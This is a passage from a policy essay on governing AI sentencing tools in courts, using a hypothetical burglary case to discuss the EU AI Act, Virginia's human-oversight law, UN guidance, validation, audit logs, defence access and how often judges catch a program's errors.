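The burglar would also have a right to an explanation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* gives the text, which entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal effects and that the person considers harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights, and a prison sentence qualifies. The court might answer that the program suggested 24 to 36 months and that the judge chose 30 after hearing from both sides. The burglar would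 then know that the court had used a program, but he might not know about the missing field. The right does not apply where other EU law already entitles the person to an explanation, as an opinion published by AlgoSoc points out.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The burglary program predicts the sentence courts would impose, so the ban doesn't cover it. If the developer added a reoffending score that used only the offender's age, job and marital status, the ban would probably apply. A score that also used the offender's convictions might fall under the high-risk rules instead.

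Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start for this kind of system from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the oversight rule.

The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the delayed rules. Before the amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* listed 2 August 2026 as the date the right takes effect, so a burglar sentenced today could argue that he already has it. The court could answer that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the delayed part contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until a court settles this, he would do better to rely on his own country's law.

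### Virginia's shorter law

Virginia's legislature passed a much simpler rule in 2025, and it is already in force. Under the Code of Virginia, the judge or other official in charge must make every decision about bail, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole, and none may be made without "the involvement of a human decision-maker". Any use of an AI tool's recommendation or prediction is "subject to any challenge or objection permitted by law". The statute defines such tools as any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. This definition might include the points system that Virginia's officers have filled in since 2002.

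Cliff Hayes, who sponsored Virginia's House Bill 1642, told WVTF that he wanted to prevent over-reliance on tools that are often biased and opaque (*State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, 2025). His original text, published by the Virginia General Assembly, defined "human oversight" as review and approval by a qualified person. Governor Glenn Youngkin returned the bill with recommended changes, according to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025), and the final text doesn't contain that definition. A judge who glances at the range and accepts it has been involved and has made the decision, but she may not have reviewed anything.

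The clause about challenges preserves the objections the law already allowed but adds none. The statute also doesn't require the court to tell the defence about the tool, and the burglar's lawyer can't object to a range that appeared only on the judge's screen. Wisconsin at least puts its warnings about COMPAS in the presentence report, where the defence can read them.

Virginia's law clearly forbids a sentence that software imposes alone, and it covers nearly every stage from arrest to release. A court elsewhere could adopt the same rule, but it would then need to decide who must do what before the judge sees a sentencing range.

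### Six people who might have caught the mistake

Two sets of United Nations recommendations help with accountability. In 2025 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, issued guidelines for courts with 15 principles. According to Rath (2025), these include explainability, outside audits, disclosure and human oversight. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes the document as practical guidance for institutions and individual judges. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, presented *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* to the General Assembly in July 2025. Satterthwaite (2025) argues that the right to an independent tribunal requires a human judge, and that the judiciary should control any tool that might affect judges' decisions.

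Neither document assigns every duty in a case like the burglar's. The table shows one way to do so.

| Who | Duty | Record that proves it | Remedy if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | State which facts the program uses and ignores, and report faults promptly | Technical description, list of versions, fault reports | Repair at the developer's cost, damages under the contract |
| Purchasing authority | Show that the court needs the program, and secure the right to inspect it | Published assessment and contract | A court can stop the use, and the authority pays for resentencing |
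| Validator | Test the program on local cases, including unusual ones | Published test plan and results | A different tester repeats the work before judges see any output |
| Judge | Form her own view first, then give her own reasons | Provisional sentence with the time, range shown, final reasons | Appeal, or discipline if she skipped the record |
| Appeal court | Decide whether a fault may have affected the sentence | Its judgment | A new sentence, or a further appeal |
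| Auditor | Check samples of accepted and rejected suggestions | Regular public report | Suspension of the program and review of past cases |

For the missing field, the developer would answer for not disclosing that the program ignored threats, and the validator for not testing the program on a case that involved one. The judge would answer only for adopting a range without finding out which factors it covered. All three can fail at once, and assigning responsibility for each failure in advance stops each party from blaming the others.

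### Buying and testing

Satterthwaite wants judges to choose the tools because whoever chooses can influence sentences. A government with overcrowded prisons might prefer a program that suggests shorter terms, and one facing an election might prefer a program that suggests longer ones. Either could change sentences without passing a law. If the judiciary chooses, it should still publish its reasons, since judges have interests too, including a lighter workload.

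To avoid the secrecy that surrounded COMPAS, the court should insist on a contractual right to inspect the program before it pays. Satterthwaite thinks privately owned tools should get no exemption from the ordinary rules of evidence. She also warns that a company may try to keep control of the court's data or charge continuing fees for access to it. The court should also check the terms of any model the program uses, since a developer such as Anthropic may forbid using its model to suggest sentences.

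South Korea's Supreme Court is avoiding some of these problems by developing its own sentencing model, trained on internal court data, at a cost of more than $7 million. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, doubt that American courts have the technical staff for such a project. They propose a secure environment, run by the judiciary, where judges can compare several companies' models and study their mistakes before using them in live cases. They also want contracts that stop a supplier from giving judges a special version, as Uber did when it identified police regulators and showed them a fake version of its app with cars that never arrived. A court testing the burglary program needs to know that judges will get the same version.

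The validator has to run the tests locally because results from one place don't reliably apply in another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence on risk tools is too weak to show how they would perform outside the settings where researchers studied them. A sentencing program has the further problem that a burglary in one country may carry twice the term it carries in a neighboring country.

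Comparing the program's ranges with the real sentences in past cases is useful, but it only shows that the program can imitate the court. The validator should also change one fact at a time in a single case, as researchers have done with language models. Trying to add a threat would have quickly revealed that the program had no field for one.

After that, the court could run the program for a few months without showing the results to judges, then test its effect by giving it to some judges and not others. Satterthwaite describes a trial of this kind that has started in Pakistan, comparing judges who have a tool called JudgeGPT with judges who don't. She notes that such studies can reveal unexpected problems.

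### The judge's first number

Suppose the judge must write down a provisional sentence before she sees the program's suggestion. She writes 18 months, sees a suggested range of 24 to 36, and then imposes 30. Anyone reading the record can see that her sentence rose by a year after she saw the range, and she has to explain why. Without the provisional sentence, nobody could tell whether she had intended 30 months from the start.

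Some judges will treat the first number as a formality, since they can change it a minute later. Others may stick to it out of pride and ignore a range that would have corrected them. The record is useful either way because it shows, over many cases, whether the program changes sentences and in which direction.

A log of departures can do harm if the judge has to give reasons only when she leaves the suggested range, because staying inside it becomes the easy option. Satterthwaite reports UNESCO's warning that judges could shift from explaining their decisions to justifying why they didn't follow the program. The court should therefore require the same reasons whether the sentence is inside or outside the range. In the burglary case, "30 months is within the suggested range" would not count as a reason.

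The log could also become a way to control judges. China's courts use AI to monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, and Satterthwaite says this encourages them to conform to the model's output. A judge may depart from that output less often if she knows her superiors are counting. Auditors should be able to use the log to assess the program, but nobody should use it to decide promotions. The difficulty is that auditors might find from the same log that one judge accepts every output within seconds. A judicial body independent of the government could look into that, after warning judges what it would look for.

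### Letting the defence try it

The defence should see the range before the hearing ends, along with the completed form, the program's version and the validator's findings. The lawyer could use these to check whether the clerk had entered the right facts and to argue that the range was too high.

Access to the program itself would help more. The lawyer could change one fact and see how the range changed, without seeing any source code or asking the developer to give up a trade secret. In this case, he would have found that the form had nowhere to enter the threat. He could then have told the judge, who could have gone back to her 18 months or gone lower. Loomis's lawyers had no way to do this with COMPAS.

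Defence lawyers need free access to the program and training in how to use it. Satterthwaite warns that expensive legal software already favours wealthy firms over lawyers with poorer clients. A right to test the program would also do little to help a defendant whose lawyer has only twenty minutes to prepare.

### On appeal

An appeal court would have to decide whether the missing field affected the sentence. The judge's provisional sentence of 18 months makes that fairly easy. If she moved from 18 to 30 months after seeing the range and gave no independent reason, the appeal court should assume that the range influenced her and resentence the burglar. He shouldn't have to prove what she was thinking. Argentina's courts disagreed about the Esquel conviction largely because they had no such record of what the judge had done with the chatbot.

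A court should also keep the records at least until the offender has finished his sentence and can no longer appeal. The AI Act will require courts to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but that minimum is shorter than many appeals and much shorter than a 30-month sentence.

An appeal corrects one sentence, but the same form may have affected hundreds of defendants, some of whom pleaded guilty and never appealed. Someone must be able to suspend the program the same day, without the supplier's agreement. From December 2027 the AI Act will require users to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and a judicial council could give itself the power to do so now. The auditor would then search old files for threats, and the court service would write to each prisoner affected and pay for a lawyer. Anyone who had already served too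 long should get compensation.

### How many mistakes a reviewer catches

All of this still relies on the judge to notice most mistakes. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed policies that require human oversight of them and argued in 2022 that people generally can't provide the oversight required. They defer to poor advice, override good advice and often can't tell the two apart. He also argued that requiring oversight makes it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm and shifts the blame for its mistakes from the people who bought it to the person using it.

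Experiments give his first point some support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 study by Green and Yiling Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted reoffending better than people who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. If they had been good at spotting its errors, they should have outperformed it. In another 2019 experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. Green and Chen later found that a risk score could change people's predictions and also make them weigh risk more heavily when deciding whom to detain.

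Those participants were mostly members of the public, and real judges override scores often. But a judge who overrides often may still override the wrong cases. A study of 62 bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, also covered in the review, found that a minority improved on the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges, and they seem to have been better at spotting relevant facts the algorithm lacked. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct. The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found no significant change in errors when the judge had a score to review.

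These studies measured forecasts, and researchers know even less about how well judges would review suggested sentences, which usually have no right answer to check against. Researchers could begin by testing whether judges catch errors that can be verified, such as a conviction the program counted twice or a threat it left out.

Satterthwaite calls the common assumption that a judge can check an AI program's work "the myth of verification". A judge can't look inside the program to find out whether it learned from discriminatory sentences. She can check its work by redoing the whole task, but then the program hasn't saved her any time. Ho and Martin asked an AI agent to analyse 88,800 public comments, and it produced a useful memo in 18 minutes. They had to inspect its steps to learn that it had taken only the top ten results from each search. A busy judge would probably have read only the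 memo and missed this gap.

Even a fairly accurate program can lead to many wrong sentences when a judge reviews its suggestions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 1,000 suggestions rest on a clear mistake of fact or law, and that judges catch and correct 20 of them. Judges would then sign the other 60 as prison sentences.

Judges may also change suggestions that were right. If N is the number of cases, e the share of wrong suggestions, c the share of those that judges catch, and f the share of good suggestions that they spoil, then

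wrong sentences after review = N × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f]

With the figures above and f at zero, this gives 60. But if judges also spoil 20 of the 920 good suggestions, the total is back to 80 and their review has not reduced it. A court that wants to rely on review therefore needs to measure both c and f. It could use training exercises with fictional files, only some of which contain a planted mistake.

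The court also has to know how many mistakes its judges make without the program. If they would have got 100 of the 1,000 cases wrong, 60 mistakes with the program is an improvement, and refusing it would leave 40 more people with the wrong sentence. If they would have got 40 wrong, the program has added 20 mistakes. People who argue for or against these tools often leave this number out, perhaps because hardly anyone has measured it.

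In this example, an auditor should check the suggestions the judge accepted as well as those she rejected. The rejected cases contain the 20 mistakes she caught, but the 60 she missed are among the 980 suggestions she accepted. If the auditor picks 100 of the accepted cases at random and reviews them from the original evidence, he should find about six mistakes and will almost certainly find at least one.

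### Whether safeguards give cover to a bad tool

Green's second point is harder to answer with better procedures, because the procedures themselves can make the program look respectable. Once a court has a validator, a log, an auditor and a trained judge, people may stop asking whether it should use the program at all. A developer can tell other courts that its product passed an audit, and a minister can tell a prisoner's family that a human judge made the decision. If money gets tight, the ministry may cut the auditor and keep the program, because the program saves time.

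Some people would therefore prefer a ban. In 2022, the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe joined the campaign groups Fair Trials and EDRi in calling for a ban on certain uses of AI that the EU was then planning to regulate (CCBE, 2025). Someone who thinks software should not suggest prison terms has no reason to change her mind because the software keeps good records.

Judges already use AI, which some give as a reason for courts to supervise it. In a 2026 survey that Ho and Martin cite, more than 60% of 112 American federal judges had used at least one AI tool in their work, and nearly a quarter had no official policy on it. A UNESCO survey reported by Satterthwaite found that up to 44% of judicial operators had used AI for work, while only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines. These findings strongly support training and rules on research and drafting, but they are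 a weak argument for buying a program that suggests sentences, because a judge who uses AI to look up cases isn't asking for a recommended sentence.

A better reply is that safeguards lend a program false legitimacy only if they can't block its use. Before testing begins, the court could publish the results that would rule the program out, such as missing more than a set number of planted mistakes or raising sentences for defendants with foreign surnames. If the program failed, the court wouldn't use it and the supplier would get no endorsement. Green himself proposed a similar rule, under which agencies would show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that the planned human oversight works, and then let the public review the case for it. That rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the program, so a court couldn't justify using it by writing "subject to human review" without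 evidence that the review works.

That answers the complaint about false respectability fairly well, at least for a court that follows its own conditions. But local testing, defence access, a second number from the judge and regular audits all take time and money, and the program's main attraction was that it would save both. Satterthwaite recommends comparing any AI tool with a simpler alternative first. For burglary, the court service could publish a table of recent sentences, sorted by guideline category and showing how often a threat or an early plea reduced the term. Both lawyers could read it and argue about where the 19-year-old belonged.
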